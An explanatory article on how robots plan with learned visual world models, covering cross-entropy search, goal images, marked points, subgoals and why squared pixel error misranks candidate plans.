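# Goal images and learned distances as objectives for robots that plan by visual prediction

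## How a robot plans with a learned model of what its camera will see

Visual model-predictive control uses camera images and a learned model to control a robot. The model takes the current image and a proposed sequence of movements and predicts the images that would follow. A search procedure tries many sequences in the model and scores each predicted result by how far it falls short of what the user wants. The robot begins the sequence with the lowest score, then takes a new image and searches again. Researchers have used the method to push objects, grasp them and fold cloth with real robot arms, though much of the recent work runs in simulation.

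The learned model, called a *world model*, predicts future observations, or compressed codes for them, from the current observation and a sequence of actions. The search procedure is the *planner*. Each action sequence it considers, together with the predicted outcome, is a *candidate*, and the number it minimises is the *cost*. The world model learns from recordings of the robot's own movements, without reference to any task. The task can therefore only be specified through the cost, and whether the robot does what its user meant depends a good deal on how well the cost reflects that intention.

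### A first system: "Deep Visual Foresight"

Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, built what they believed to be the first robot that could handle unfamiliar objects by planning with a learned video model. Ten robot arms, each facing a bin of 10 to 20 objects, made 50,000 pushing attempts, with a program choosing the gripper's target positions at random. A neural network then learned to predict upcoming camera frames from the two latest frames, the gripper's poses and the commands about to be sent. Its training error was the difference in pixel values between the predicted and recorded frames, so it needed no rewards or human labels.

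A user specified the task only at test time, by marking a pixel on an object and the point it should move to (one of several ways to state a task). The network predicts each frame by shifting the pixels of the previous one, so the same shifts give a probability for where the marked pixel will end up. The planner looked for the commands that made the pixel most likely to reach the goal point, which is equivalent to minimizing the negative of that probability.

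The planner had limited time to search because the arm needed a new command roughly every 200 milliseconds. It planned three steps ahead, about 800 milliseconds. For the first move, it ran four rounds of 40 candidates and kept the best ten from each round. After that, it had time for only one round of 20. Finn and Levine also held the command constant over the three steps, which left far fewer numbers to search over.

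On pushing tasks with objects absent from the training data, planning with the learned model reduced the marked pixel's average distance from its goal from 5.10 pixels to 2.52, in images 64 pixels wide. Random commands left it 4.05 pixels away. A simple controller that moved the gripper along the line from the pixel to the goal left it 3.19 pixels away, but needed a camera calibration that the learned system did not. The learned system's margin over that controller is modest, given ten tasks and a spread of more than a pixel in both results. Finn and Levine wanted to show that a model with no prior knowledge of objects or contact could support useful pushing at all, and did not claim precision.

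### Why the robot keeps replanning

In *model-predictive control* (MPC), the robot plans a short way ahead, executes the first action or actions, observes the result and plans again. The number of steps the planner predicts is its *planning horizon*. A long horizon lets the planner find actions that help only later, but errors build up because the world model uses each prediction as input for the next. Replanning from a new image discards the accumulated error.

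Replanning also lets the robot recover from surprises. In *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), which describes a later and larger version of the same system, a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper halfway through a task. The arm grasped it again and brought it to the goal, although the program had no rule for dropped objects. But if the search returns a push at one step and a grasp at the next, replanning can make the arm alternate between the two indefinitely. Ebert and colleagues dealt with this by starting each search near the plan found at the previous step.

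### The cross-entropy method, step by step

Most of these planners search with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which samples candidates, keeps the best few, and samples again near those. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete configuration. In its world model, an encoder turns each image into a *latent*, here a vector of 192 numbers, and a predictor maps the current latent and an action to the next latent instead of predicting pixels. The user states the task with a *goal image*, a picture of the scene as it should look at the end.

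In PushT, a simulated task, a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given position. In their setup, each planner step covers five simulator steps and the horizon is five planner steps, so each candidate covers 25 simulator steps. Each simulator step takes two coordinates, so a candidate is a list of 50 numbers.

1. Draw 300 such lists from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one.
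2. For each list, start from the latent of the current image and apply the predictor five times.
3. Compute the cost C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖², the squared distance between the last predicted latent ẑ and the latent z_g of the goal image. This is a *terminal cost*: it scores only the last predicted state.
4. Sort the 300 candidates by cost and keep the 30 cheapest, known as the elites.
5. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elites.
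6. Go back to the first step with the new distribution, for 30 rounds in all. The final mean is the plan.

A single plan takes 9,000 cost evaluations, 300 in each of 30 rounds. In their other environments, Maes and colleagues used ten rounds, or 3,000 evaluations. They executed all 25 steps of a plan before replanning, whereas Finn and Levine's arm replanned after every command. A navigation task with a limit of 50 steps therefore allows two plans per attempt.

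CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan. It can settle around a mediocre group of candidates, and it works less well as the list of numbers grows. Ebert and colleagues preferred it partly because a sampling method can reject any candidate whose actions fall outside the range in the training data, where there is little reason to trust the world model's predictions.

### Only the ranking counts

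The procedure above uses the cost only to select the best 30 candidates, the elites. The new mean is a plain average of the elites, so a candidate that narrowly made the cut counts as much as one that made it easily. Given the same random draws, doubling every cost, adding a constant to all of them or taking their square roots would produce exactly the same plan. The order within the best 30 does not matter either, nor does the order among the 270 that the planner discards.

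Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, point out that an error shared by the costs of all candidates doesn't change which one the robot chooses. A robot can therefore plan well with a model that is badly wrong about how the scene will look, provided the model adds the same error to every candidate's cost. A model with a low average error may still lead to poor plans if it misses the small differences between one push and another.

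In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prediction error with how well a model ranks candidate plans, using four families of world model on four tasks. They split each prediction error into a part common to all candidates from the same starting state and a part specific to each candidate. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model family and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the candidate-specific part improved the ranking more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more error.

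The common part can still affect planning, because an error shared by all the latents can change their costs by different amounts. Suppose the predictor displaces every predicted latent by the same vector e. Under squared distance, the difference in cost between candidates i and j then shifts by 2⟨e, pᵢ − pⱼ⟩, where pᵢ and pⱼ are their predicted latents. The shift is zero only when e is orthogonal to pᵢ − pⱼ. Otherwise it can reverse the order of the two candidates. This may be why Min and colleagues, in a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, found that correcting the common part helped more on two tasks.

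### What the user wants and what the planner receives

In an example from Ebert and colleagues, a user asks for a cup in front of a plate. Many outcomes would be acceptable, since the plate may stand anywhere on the table and the arm may finish in any position. *Task success* means that the world ends up in this set of acceptable outcomes. An experimenter can check this without using the cost function, by measuring where the objects are. On PushT, for instance, Jia and colleagues count the block as placed if it ends within 20 units of its goal position, on a canvas 512 units wide, and within 20 degrees of its goal angle.

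The planner has no access to that check. It only compares costs computed from predicted images or latents. Let G be the set of acceptable outcomes and s(a) the actual outcome of action sequence a. The user wants s(a) to lie in G, but the planner returns the a with the lowest cost among those it tried, and nothing in the search itself ensures that this a leads to an outcome in G. If all 9,000 candidates would fail, the planner still returns the one with the lowest cost.

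A plan with a low cost can still fail. In a simulated door-opening task, Jia and colleagues' planner chose an action with a lower cost than a demonstration known to open the door. When they turned the predicted latent back into an image, it showed the door open, but in the simulator the door stopped halfway.

### Prediction, cost and search

A plan can fail for three reasons. The world model may have mispredicted what an action would do, the cost function may have ranked a bad outcome above a good one, or the search may never have tested a good action.

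Finn and Levine's paper contains an early example of each of the first two failures. In one trial, the robot was supposed to rotate a bottle, and the planner chose a push that the model predicted would turn it. The push went too close to the centre of mass and the bottle slid along with the arm, so the prediction was wrong. In another trial, the robot was supposed to leave a can where it stood. When the arm passed in front of the can, the tracker following the marked pixel jumped from the can to the arm, and the planner then scored the arm's motion instead of the can's. The arm later bumped into the can. Better video prediction would not obviously have helped, because the fault was in what the objective measured.

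In a search failure, by contrast, the planner would choose the right plan if it sampled it, but it never does. On one PushT task, Jia and colleagues computed the planner's cost for a known solution and got 0.091, while the lowest cost among the 900 candidates they had recorded from the search was 0.33.

Researchers classify planning failures differently. Jia and colleagues separate search failures from "scoring" failures, which include both bad predictions and bad costs because the planner always computes its cost on a prediction. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) excludes search failures by fixing the set of candidates, then divides the remaining failures in two. A wrong pick counts as a prediction failure if choosing by the true futures would have given a near-optimal result, and as an objective failure otherwise. Combining the two schemes gives the three sources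 of failure, which are search, prediction and the objective.

Keeping prediction and cost separate matters because a cost that works well on real images can fail on predicted ones. On Metaworld, a suite of simulated arm tasks that includes the door, Jia and colleagues tested how often the cost ranks a randomly chosen success ahead of a randomly chosen failure. It did so 94% of the time on the images the simulator reached, but only 54% of the time on the model's predictions of those images, where chance would be 50%.

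Perfect prediction does not guarantee success either. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, an *oracle predictor*, in a navigation task with two rooms and a door. Success fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%, which the paper attributes to the search. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports a similar small drop in the same environment but seeks the explanation in the shape of the cost around the points where the robot got stuck. Using an oracle predictor rules out prediction error as the cause of the remaining failures, but telling whether the search or the cost is responsible takes further tests, described later.

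### One predictor, many goals

The world model is not tied to a particular goal because it is trained without one. Maes and colleagues trained theirs on recorded images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. Ebert and colleagues used one video model with three interchangeable objectives: the distance of marked pixels from their targets, a version that also compares the scene with a goal image, and a success classifier based on a few examples. With a single model and pixel targets, their robot brought the object within 15 pixels of its target on 75% of 16 pushing, grasping and cloth-folding tasks.

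The training data limits that neutrality. Random arm movements rarely produce a grasp, so a model trained on them predicts grasps poorly and the planner seldom finds a way to grasp. Ebert and colleagues had to add a reflex that closed the gripper whenever it came near the table. With the reflex, about a fifth of the recordings with rigid objects contained some kind of grasp.

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposed an agent in which one module predicts the state of the world and a separate module computes a cost. LeWorldModel belongs to the family of predictors that the paper introduced. Because the modules are separate, one can change the cost and leave the rest alone. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, did this with a reproduction of LeWorldModel in the two-room task. With the usual squared latent distance, the planner reached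 13 of 50 goals that lay 100 steps away. Singh then froze the encoder and predictor, kept the same search, and replaced the distance with a learned estimate of how many steps remained to the goal. The planner reached 49 of 50. This is one simple environment and one trained copy of the model, but in that setting the original world model was already good enough to reach nearly all the goals.

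## Stating the task: marked points, goal images, image sequences and examples of success

Before a planner can score a prediction, the user has to state the task in a form that can be compared with it. The user can mark points in the camera image, supply a picture of the finished scene or a series of pictures leading up to it, or give several examples of success. These forms differ in which tasks they suit and how much work they take, and most add requirements that the user never intended.

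In the earlier example from Ebert and colleagues, the goal is to have a cup in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. An ideal statement of this task would specify only the relation between the two objects.

### Marked points

With marked points, the user clicks on the cup and then on a spot in front of the plate. As in Finn and Levine's system, the video model gives a probability distribution Pₜ over where the clicked pixel will be at each future step t. Instead of maximising the probability of the goal point, Ebert and colleagues minimised the expected distance to it:

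c = Σₜ E[‖d̂ₜ − d_g‖], with d̂ₜ drawn from Pₜ

Here d̂ₜ is a possible position of the pixel at step t, d_g is the goal point, and the sum runs over every step in the planning horizon. At each step, the planner multiplies the distance from each possible position to the goal by the probability of that position, then adds up the results.

The change matters when the goal is too far to reach within the planning horizon. Every candidate push then has almost no chance of moving the cup to the goal point, so that probability barely separates good pushes from bad ones. The expected distance still falls whenever the cup moves toward the goal. A push with an unpredictable result also tends to have a larger expected distance, because part of the predicted distribution lies far from the goal.

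The user can mark several points, and the planner adds up their costs. To keep an object in place, the user marks a point on it and sets the goal to the same position. Ebert and colleagues tested this on eight arrangements in which the robot had to push one object around another. Their older video model could not recover an object once the gripper had passed in front of it, and the robot moved the target only 0.83 pixels closer to its goal, in images 64 pixels wide. With a model that could also copy pixels from the first frame, the robot moved the target 10.6 pixels closer. The obstacle moved only about a pixel with either model.

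Marking points takes the user little effort and is robust to clutter, since the objective depends only on the marked pixels. But points express the cup request poorly. The spot in front of the plate is a fixed place in the image, so if someone moves the plate after the click, the robot will bring the cup to the spot in front of where the plate used to be. The objective also doesn't penalize the arm for pushing the plate aside on the way. The user could mark a second point to keep the plate in place, but that would add a requirement that was not part of the request. A single camera view also leaves depth ambiguous, so for tasks such as lifting an object to a particular height, Ebert and colleagues had the user mark points in the images of two cameras.

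### Keeping track of the marked object

Each time the robot replans, it needs the marked pixel's current position. Errors add up if it relies on the video model's earlier predictions, so Ebert and colleagues trained a second network for *registration*, which means finding the pixels in two images that show the same thing. The network takes two images and outputs a displacement for every pixel. It compares the current image with the start image and, if the user has supplied one, with a goal image in which the object is also marked. If d₀ is the marked pixel in the start image and F₀ is the displacement map between that image and the current one, the object's current position is d₀ + F₀(d₀). The goal image gives a second estimate in the same way.

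Late in a task, the object has often moved too far from its starting place for the network to match it to the start image, but it has become easier to match to the goal image. The planner therefore computes a cost from each match and weights it by the inverse of the colour difference between the matched pixels. A poor match usually has a large colour difference and so gets little weight. Ebert and colleagues point out that this check can fail, because the network may match the object to another of the same colour.

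Registration was tested on pushes of 15 and 30 centimetres. A push counted as successful if the object ended within 15 pixels of its goal, about 7.5 centimetres. On the 15 short pushes, the robot succeeded 83% of the time whether it tracked the object with the video model's own predictions, a standard OpenCV tracker or registration. On the 20 long pushes, it succeeded 20% of the time with the model's predictions, 45% with the standard tracker and 66% with registration. With only 20 tasks, the gap between the standard tracker and registration is about four pushes, but the drop to 20% is hard to attribute to chance. The goal was equally clear in all three cases, but the robot knew the object's position better in some than in others, and a distance to the goal means little without that knowledge.

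Ebert and colleagues also compared their planner with a hand-written program that grasped at the marked pixel, lifted the arm and carried the object to the goal point. The program had the advantage of a calibrated camera, and neither system tracked the object during the attempt. On a set of 16 tasks, the planner succeeded at 12 and the program at three. The program managed some of the cloth folding but almost none of the tasks that involved moving a rigid object. Two clicks can therefore specify quite a range of tasks, provided the planner can find a way to do them.

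### What a goal image adds and what it omits

A goal image specifies the whole scene. For the cup, the user would supply a picture of it standing in front of the plate. But this picture shows only one of many acceptable outcomes, because it also fixes the plate's position, the arm's pose, the shadows and a spoon that happened to be lying nearby. If the plate is now somewhere else, matching the picture means moving it too. The picture doesn't indicate which of these details matter to the user, and if the planner simply compares pixels, a difference in the arm's pose can easily count for more than a difference in the cup's position.

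*RT-Sketch* (2024) describes goal images as over-specified and proposes hand-drawn sketches instead. A sketch can leave out objects that don't matter to the task, such as a spoon. The paper is about a *policy*, a network that maps the current observation and a goal directly to an action without planning, but the same reasoning applies to a planner that can compare its predictions with a sketch.

A goal image can also leave out part of the task. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for a common robotics benchmark, notes that many different placements fit the goal image equally well if an object is out of view, and that the image may not show that one object should be inside another. A closed cupboard, for example, looks the same whether or not the cup is in it. Images also show little about force, since a lid looks the same whether it is tight or loose. A cost function that scores only the last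 predicted image cannot distinguish a candidate plan that carries a full cup upright from one that spills half of it outside the camera's view.

Over-specification does no harm when the user wants everything in its place. In *Transporters with Visual Foresight for Solving Unseen Rearrangement Tasks* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022), a robot built block structures from a single top-down picture of the finished structure. The picture recorded height as well as colour at every pixel, which resolves some of the ambiguity about depth. An imitation network proposed several pick-and-place actions, a learned model predicted the picture that would follow each one, and the planner searched a few actions ahead. The planner scored each prediction by its mean absolute difference from the goal picture and favoured shorter plans. On three structures not in the training data, a real robot succeeded 63.3% of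 the time, compared with 30% for an established imitation network alone.

### Where the picture comes from

In most benchmarks, the goal image is a later frame from the same recording as the start image. The number of recorded steps between the two is the *goal offset*. Such a frame has advantages that a user's picture would lack: the robot can certainly reach the state it shows, the arm is in a plausible pose, and the lighting matches. A user has no such frame. To photograph the cup in front of the plate, they would have to do the task themselves and then put the cup back.

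An image editor can instead produce the goal image from the current camera image and a sentence describing the task. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such images are by giving them to two existing policies on CALVIN, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Their own generator, a small open image editor with extra training, locates the object, predicts the region where it should end up, and then paints the goal image.

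With the better of the two policies, the robot completed 73.1% of single-step tasks using these generated images, nearly matching the 73.6% it achieved with true pictures of the outcome. Success was 63.3% with images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a much larger commercial editor, and 50.3% with images from the small editor without the extra training. Removing the step that predicts where the object should end up reduced success to 60.1%. The second policy was more sensitive to image quality, completing 39.0% of tasks with true pictures, 29.2% with the generated ones and 13.2% with Gemini's.

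The differences grew when the robot had to do several tasks in a row, because each generated image was the starting point for the next edit and mistakes accumulated. Over five steps, the first policy succeeded 30.9% of the time with Chatterjee and colleagues' images and 4.4% with Gemini's. On another benchmark, which imitates a particular real robot, Gemini did better, with 12.5% against 10.4%, but the difference was only two attempts out of 96.

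Chatterjee and colleagues also asked what made a goal image useful. Across nine image generators on CALVIN, showing the right object in the right final place had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the policies' success, while the correlation for photorealism was at most 0.25. This may not carry over to planners. A policy can learn from its training data to ignore odd lighting, but a distance between images or latents may penalize every candidate for it, and not necessarily by the same amount.

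An edited image may also show something physically impossible, such as a cup sunk halfway into the table. *VerifLM* (2026) uses the edited image only as a first proposal. It estimates the pose (position and orientation) of one object relative to the other, corrects the parts that look uncertain and checks the result in a simulator for collisions and stability. A relative pose suits the cup request fairly well because it moves with the plate, but it still specifies just one of many possible spots in front of the plate. Some goal images are hard to produce at all. *Envision* (2025) highlights this difficulty for goals that look very different from the current scene, as in tasks with soft objects that change shape.

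Other systems turn the sentence directly into a goal latent, without a picture. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) points out that a sentence describes a set of states, but the planner gets a single latent. A network therefore has to choose one outcome from the set, as the photographer does with a goal image. Planning with one version of that network gave an average success rate of 19.5% over four groups of tasks, compared with 35.3% for planning with the true goal frame. *Grounded World Model* (2026) avoids the choice by predicting in the latent space of a model that already relates videos to text, so the planner can compare a predicted future with the sentence itself.

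A robot that accepts instructions may still depend on a goal image. In *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026), by Chahe and Zhou, the instruction only influences which action sequences the planner tries first. The planner still scores them by latent distance to a picture of the destination.

### Why planners need subgoals

Even a perfect goal image may be of little use when the goal is many steps away. Nair and Finn (2019), in *Hierarchical Foresight*, give the example of a robot that has to open a drawer and put a book in it. The goal image shows the book in the open drawer, but hardly anything the robot does before the last stage makes the scene look more like that image. Planning as far ahead as the last stage doesn't help much either, because the predictions become unreliable after the first stage.

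The usual remedy is to give the planner a series of *subgoal images*, which show intermediate states on the way to the goal. For the drawer, they might show the gripper on the handle, then the open drawer, then the gripper at the book. Each state is close enough to the one before it for the cost function to be informative and the predictions to be accurate. A person can supply these images, but must then make several instead of one. According to *Grounded World Model*, the V-JEPA 2-AC robot system needs two subgoal images and a final goal image just to pick up an object and put it down.

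Nair and Finn had the robot find its own subgoals. They trained an image generator on recordings of random movements, so that it could turn a vector of eight numbers into a plausible picture of the current scene. The planner then looked for the K pictures s₁ to s_K that made the hardest part of the journey as easy as possible:

minimise over s₁, …, s_K: max{C(s₀, s₁), C(s₁, s₂), …, C(s_K, s_g)}

C(a, b) is the lowest cost the ordinary planner can find when it plans from image a to image b in the video model, s₀ is the current image, and s_g is the goal image. CEM also searches for the subgoals. Each round samples 200 lists of subgoals and keeps as elites the 40 whose worst segment has the lowest cost. Nair and Finn used the worst segment because minimizing the total cost may not split the task evenly. On a straight line, for instance, any point between start and goal gives the same total,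 even one right next to the start. The choice made little difference in a maze with two subgoals, where success was 54% with the worst segment and 53% with the average.

The subgoals themselves mattered much more. In a simulated task where an arm had to close a door and push two blocks off a desk, the success rate was about 15% with zero or one subgoal and over 42% with two. In the maze, it rose from 33% without subgoals to 47% with one and 54% with two. Giving the ordinary planner five times as many samples, still without subgoals, raised success only from 33% to 35%.

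With a fixed search budget, performance dropped with more than two subgoals, and the method failed with five or more, probably because the search could no longer find a good list. Nair and Finn also tried placing subgoals by hand exactly at the gaps in the maze's walls. These usually worked best but still not perfectly, so they concluded that prediction and cost needed work even over short distances.

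### When the search for subgoals goes wrong

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea with LeWorldModel. They left the trained model unchanged and added an upper level that plans with *macro-actions*, codes of 32 numbers that each summarise a stretch of movement. A second predictor estimates the latent that each macro-action leads to. The upper level searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose last predicted latent is close to the goal, then passes the first predicted latent to the ordinary planner as a subgoal.

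On PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, this free search lowered the success rate at every goal offset tested. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for LeWorldModel alone, the free search, and two repaired versions.

| Planner | Offset 25 | Offset 50 | Offset 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Subgoals from free search | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Subgoals from constrained search, updated on the way | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
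| Subgoals from constrained search, fixed at the start | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the generated subgoals with latents of real frames from the recording. Success at an offset of 50 rose to 73.3%, so the ordinary planner could follow good subgoals, and the problem was the generated ones. They then compared the upper level's predictions with the recording at each of two stages. The squared error was 0.081 at the first stage and 0.216 at the second with the recorded macro-actions, and 0.347 and 0.011 with the macro-actions that the search chose. The search had found macro-actions that seemed to lead almost exactly to the goal, but through an intermediate state far from anything in the recording.

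A subgoal can differ from the recording and still be useful, but when Caselli and colleagues turned these subgoals back into images, the images were blurred and didn't correspond to positions that the pusher and block could reach. The search scored only the last predicted latent, so it didn't penalize such subgoals. The upper level was also trained only on macro-actions from real movements, while the search could try any 32 numbers as a macro-action.

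The fix was to sample only near macro-actions from the training recordings, which nearly doubled success at an offset of 75 steps compared with planning without subgoals. At an offset of 50, it beat planning without subgoals only when the robot also kept its initial list of subgoals. At 75, keeping the initial list was worse than updating it, presumably because early mistakes affected more steps.

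These gains probably overstate the hierarchy's advantage somewhat. At an offset of 50, its lower level alone sampled 900 candidates per round, while LeWorldModel without subgoals sampled 300. Caselli and colleagues also tried more settings for the hierarchy than for the baseline and reported the best result for each. On a second task, moving a cube, subgoals also helped at the longest offset, with 69.3% against 53.3% without them. The free search did nearly as well there, at 66.7%, so how much the constraint matters seems to depend on the task.

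### Subgoals learned from demonstrations

A planner can avoid this problem by predicting subgoals instead of searching for them. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) also started from LeWorldModel, but trained a second network on successful demonstrations to predict the latent 25 steps ahead. The ordinary planner then finds actions that lead to that latent, and after 25 steps the network predicts the next one. This method needs no goal image because the network has learned where successful attempts usually go next.

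Masip and colleagues tested this on PushT, using 256 attempts per setting. The better version of their method succeeded 96.09% of the time when it started 25 steps before the end of a successful recording, about the same as LeWorldModel with a goal image (94.53%). From 75 steps before the end, it succeeded 91.80% of the time and LeWorldModel 3.52%. From random starting positions, it succeeded 82.42% of the time and LeWorldModel never did. The last comparison is a little unfair to LeWorldModel because its goal image came from another successful attempt and so also fixed the pusher's final position, although only the block counted for success. Even so, such details can't explain the much larger gap at 75 steps than at 25.

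The failures show that a subgoal can also specify too much. Sometimes the predicted latent seemed correct but the pusher drifted away. Masip and colleagues suspect this happens when the pusher is too far from its position in the subgoal. In other cases the subgoal was of poor quality or did not contain the pusher.

To state a task this way, the user must provide demonstrations instead of pictures. The main experiments used 8,318 of them, though 200 carefully selected ones still gave 76.17% from random starts. The demonstrations need not include recorded actions, since the network learns only from images. In principle, demonstrations with the plate in many different places could convey the cup request better than any single goal image. The world model can still be used for any goal, but the network that predicts subgoals works only for the task in its demonstrations, so a new task needs new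 demonstrations.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of that flexibility by adding an instruction. Its model predicts a subgoal latent from the current image, a sentence and a number between 0 and 1 that specifies how much of the task should be complete at that subgoal. Given several such numbers, the model predicts a series of subgoals through to the end of the task, which the planner updates at every step.

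Barbeau and colleagues use a less strict objective than the distance to the next subgoal. For each subgoal, the planner computes a smoothed minimum of the distances between that subgoal and the states along the candidate's predicted path. It then sums these values, giving later subgoals less weight. The robot can therefore pass near a subgoal at any time, and can aim past the first one if that is easier. They report that over short and medium distances, this performs nearly as well as planning with real future frames as subgoals.

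Splitting the instruction into stages can also help. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, giving the robot a single sentence led to about 4% success on pushing tasks. Giving it one sentence per stage, starting with getting behind the object, raised success to about the level of planning with the true goal frame. Giving it a true frame for each stage worked far better than either.

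How much a planner can gain from better subgoals depends on the task. *GEMS* (2026) measured this by giving the planner, at every step, the frame that an expert had reached 15 steps later. With these subgoals, the planner succeeded 94.0% of the time on a task with one cube, 79.3% on Meta-World and 35.6% on Cube-double, a harder cube task. The subgoals that GEMS generates closed 97.7% of the gap between planning without subgoals and planning with the expert's frames on the one-cube task, 68.2% on Meta-World and 49.8% on Cube-double.

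### Examples of success

Several pictures of success can show what successful outcomes have in common, which a single picture cannot. For the cup, the user might take five photographs with the cup in front of the plate, moving the plate and the arm each time so that only the relation between cup and plate stays the same. Ebert and colleagues note that this takes more effort than clicking on a few pixels but lets the user describe a wider range of goals.

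## Scoring by pixel difference

Once the user has supplied a goal image, the simplest cost is the difference between that image and the predicted one, pixel by pixel. If Î(p) is the predicted colour at pixel p and I_g(p) is the colour there in the goal image, the *squared pixel error* is

C = Σₚ ‖Î(p) − I_g(p)‖²

Some planners divide this by the number of pixels, which doesn't affect the ranking, and some add up the errors of all the predicted frames instead of using only the last. The cost needs no training or labels, and it is zero when the prediction reproduces the goal image exactly. The problems arise in how it ranks candidates whose predictions don't match the goal image exactly.

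### Why the planner matches the arm first

Suppose the robot's arm covers 500 pixels of the image and the object covers 40. Every mismatched pixel has a squared difference of 0.25.

One candidate moves the object to its goal position but leaves the arm somewhere else. The arm causes mismatches at the 500 pixels where it is and the 500 pixels where the goal image shows it, so the score is (500 + 500) × 0.25 = 250. A second candidate moves the arm to its place in the goal image but never touches the object. Its score is (40 + 40) × 0.25 = 20, so the planner, which minimizes the score, chooses it over the first.

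The planner would choose the first candidate only if the arm ended up almost exactly where it is in the goal image. If the arm overlaps its goal position by k pixels, the cost is 2(500 − k) × 0.25, which is below 20 only when k is more than 460.

Ebert and colleagues describe a common failure in which the arm and shadows dominate the pixel error, so the planner matches the arm's position but not the positions of smaller objects. They turned to marked points and classifiers for this reason.

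A candidate that gets both the arm and the object right has zero pixel error, so pixel error identifies the best possible outcome. It misleads the planner when no candidate gets both right, which often happens when the goal lies beyond the planning horizon.

### No credit for getting closer

If the object is 8 pixels wide and 5 tall and slides sideways towards its target, its share of the cost is 20 at any distance of 8 pixels or more. Moving it from 30 pixels away to 10 therefore leaves its share unchanged. The share falls only once the object starts to overlap the target, and is then 2.5d at a distance of d pixels.

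A push that brings the object halfway therefore scores no better than one that leaves it where it was. Their ranking depends on the arm and any prediction errors. The expected distance used with marked points avoids this problem.

The arm's size gives it an advantage here too. If the arm is 25 pixels wide and 20 tall, its share of the cost starts to fall when it is 25 pixels from its goal position. Each pixel of movement then lowers the cost by 10, four times as much as for the object.

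### Lighting, shadows and blur

Suppose the room is brighter than it was in the goal image, which adds δ to every pixel of a greyscale prediction. The cost becomes

C + 2δ Σₚ (Î(p) − I_g(p)) + Nδ²

where N is the number of pixels. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a δ of 0.1 adds about 41 through the last term alone, twice the object's share. But this term is the same for every candidate. So is the middle term if the candidates only move things around within the view, because that leaves the total brightness unchanged. Uniform brightening can thus double the cost without changing the ranking.

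Shadows cause more trouble because they move with the arm and so differ between candidates. A misplaced shadow of 200 pixels with a brightness difference of only 0.2 adds 2 × 200 × 0.04 = 16, nearly as much as the misplaced object.

Blur distorts the cost in another way. When a model trained on squared error is unsure what will happen, its best prediction is the average of the possible images. If a push is equally likely to leave the object on its target or well to one side, the prediction shows a half-transparent object in both places. The difference at each of those 80 pixels is half as large as it would be for a clear miss, so the squared difference is a quarter as large, and the cost is 80 × 0.0625 = 5. The two real outcomes would cost 0 and 20, or 10 on average.

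In general, the error of the average image is lower than the average error of the outcomes, and the difference is the variance of the outcomes. Pixel error therefore makes unpredictable pushes look better than they are. An object blurred until it disappears gives an error of only 10, half that of an object shown clearly in the wrong place.

### The same imbalance in training

Many video models are also trained to minimize squared pixel error, which creates a similar problem before planning starts. A network with limited capacity reduces its total error most by predicting large things accurately. In the example above, a tenth of the arm contributes more to the error than the whole object.

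*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) gives the example of a robot picking up a pen from a cluttered desk. Ordinary training weights everything on the desk equally, although the robot needs accurate predictions only for the pen and the objects next to it.

They also worked out how much error a planner can tolerate. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best candidate, cᵢ the true cost of any other candidate i, and ĉ the corresponding predicted costs. The planner is sure to choose a candidate within ε of the best if two conditions hold:

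- |c₁ − ĉ₁| < ε for the best candidate
- |cᵢ − ĉᵢ| < (cᵢ − c₁) − ε for every candidate that is worse than the best by more than ε

The permitted prediction error is larger for worse candidates. If the best candidate scores 2, where lower is better, and ε is 5, the prediction for a candidate that scores 100 can be off by almost 93, but the prediction for one that scores 10 must be within 3.

Nair and colleagues checked this in a simple navigation task where the planner chose among 100 action sequences using the true model. They added noise to the predictions for ten sequences at a time, from the ten best to the ten worst. Noise for the ten best sharply reduced success, while noise for the ten worst had almost no effect.

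### Predicting what differs from the goal

Their remedy was a goal-aware model, which receives the goal image along with the current one and predicts the difference between the goal image and each future image. Anything that looks the same in both cancels out, so the network doesn't need to use capacity on it. The difference also shrinks as the scene approaches the goal, which makes states near the goal easier to predict.

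Training needs no labels. Nair and colleagues cut recordings of random movements into stretches of 30 steps and treated the last frame of each stretch as its goal.

In a simulated block-pushing task, the goal-aware model had the highest average prediction error of all the models over 1,000 random action sequences, but by far the lowest on the ten sequences that came closest to the goal. A version that predicted the difference from the first frame instead of the goal had higher error on those ten.

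They then tested planning on four tasks, with 200 attempts at each: pushing one block, pushing two blocks, closing a door and opening a door. They compared the goal-aware model with a standard latent model, a model whose latents came from predicting actions, and a policy trained without a predictive model. The goal-aware model had the highest success rate on all four tasks, and on three of them it led the other methods by 10 to 20 percentage points.

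This is good evidence that the training target matters, but it doesn't show that pixel error works as a planning objective, because the planner used the squared distance between latents. The new training changed those latents as well as the predictions, and either change could account for part of the gain.

Nair and colleagues tested prediction, but not control, on recordings from real robots. The goal-aware version of a larger video model had lower error than the ordinary version on sequences that reached the goal. A version that was given the goal image but still predicted whole frames did equally well, so predicting the difference gave no further improvement in this test.

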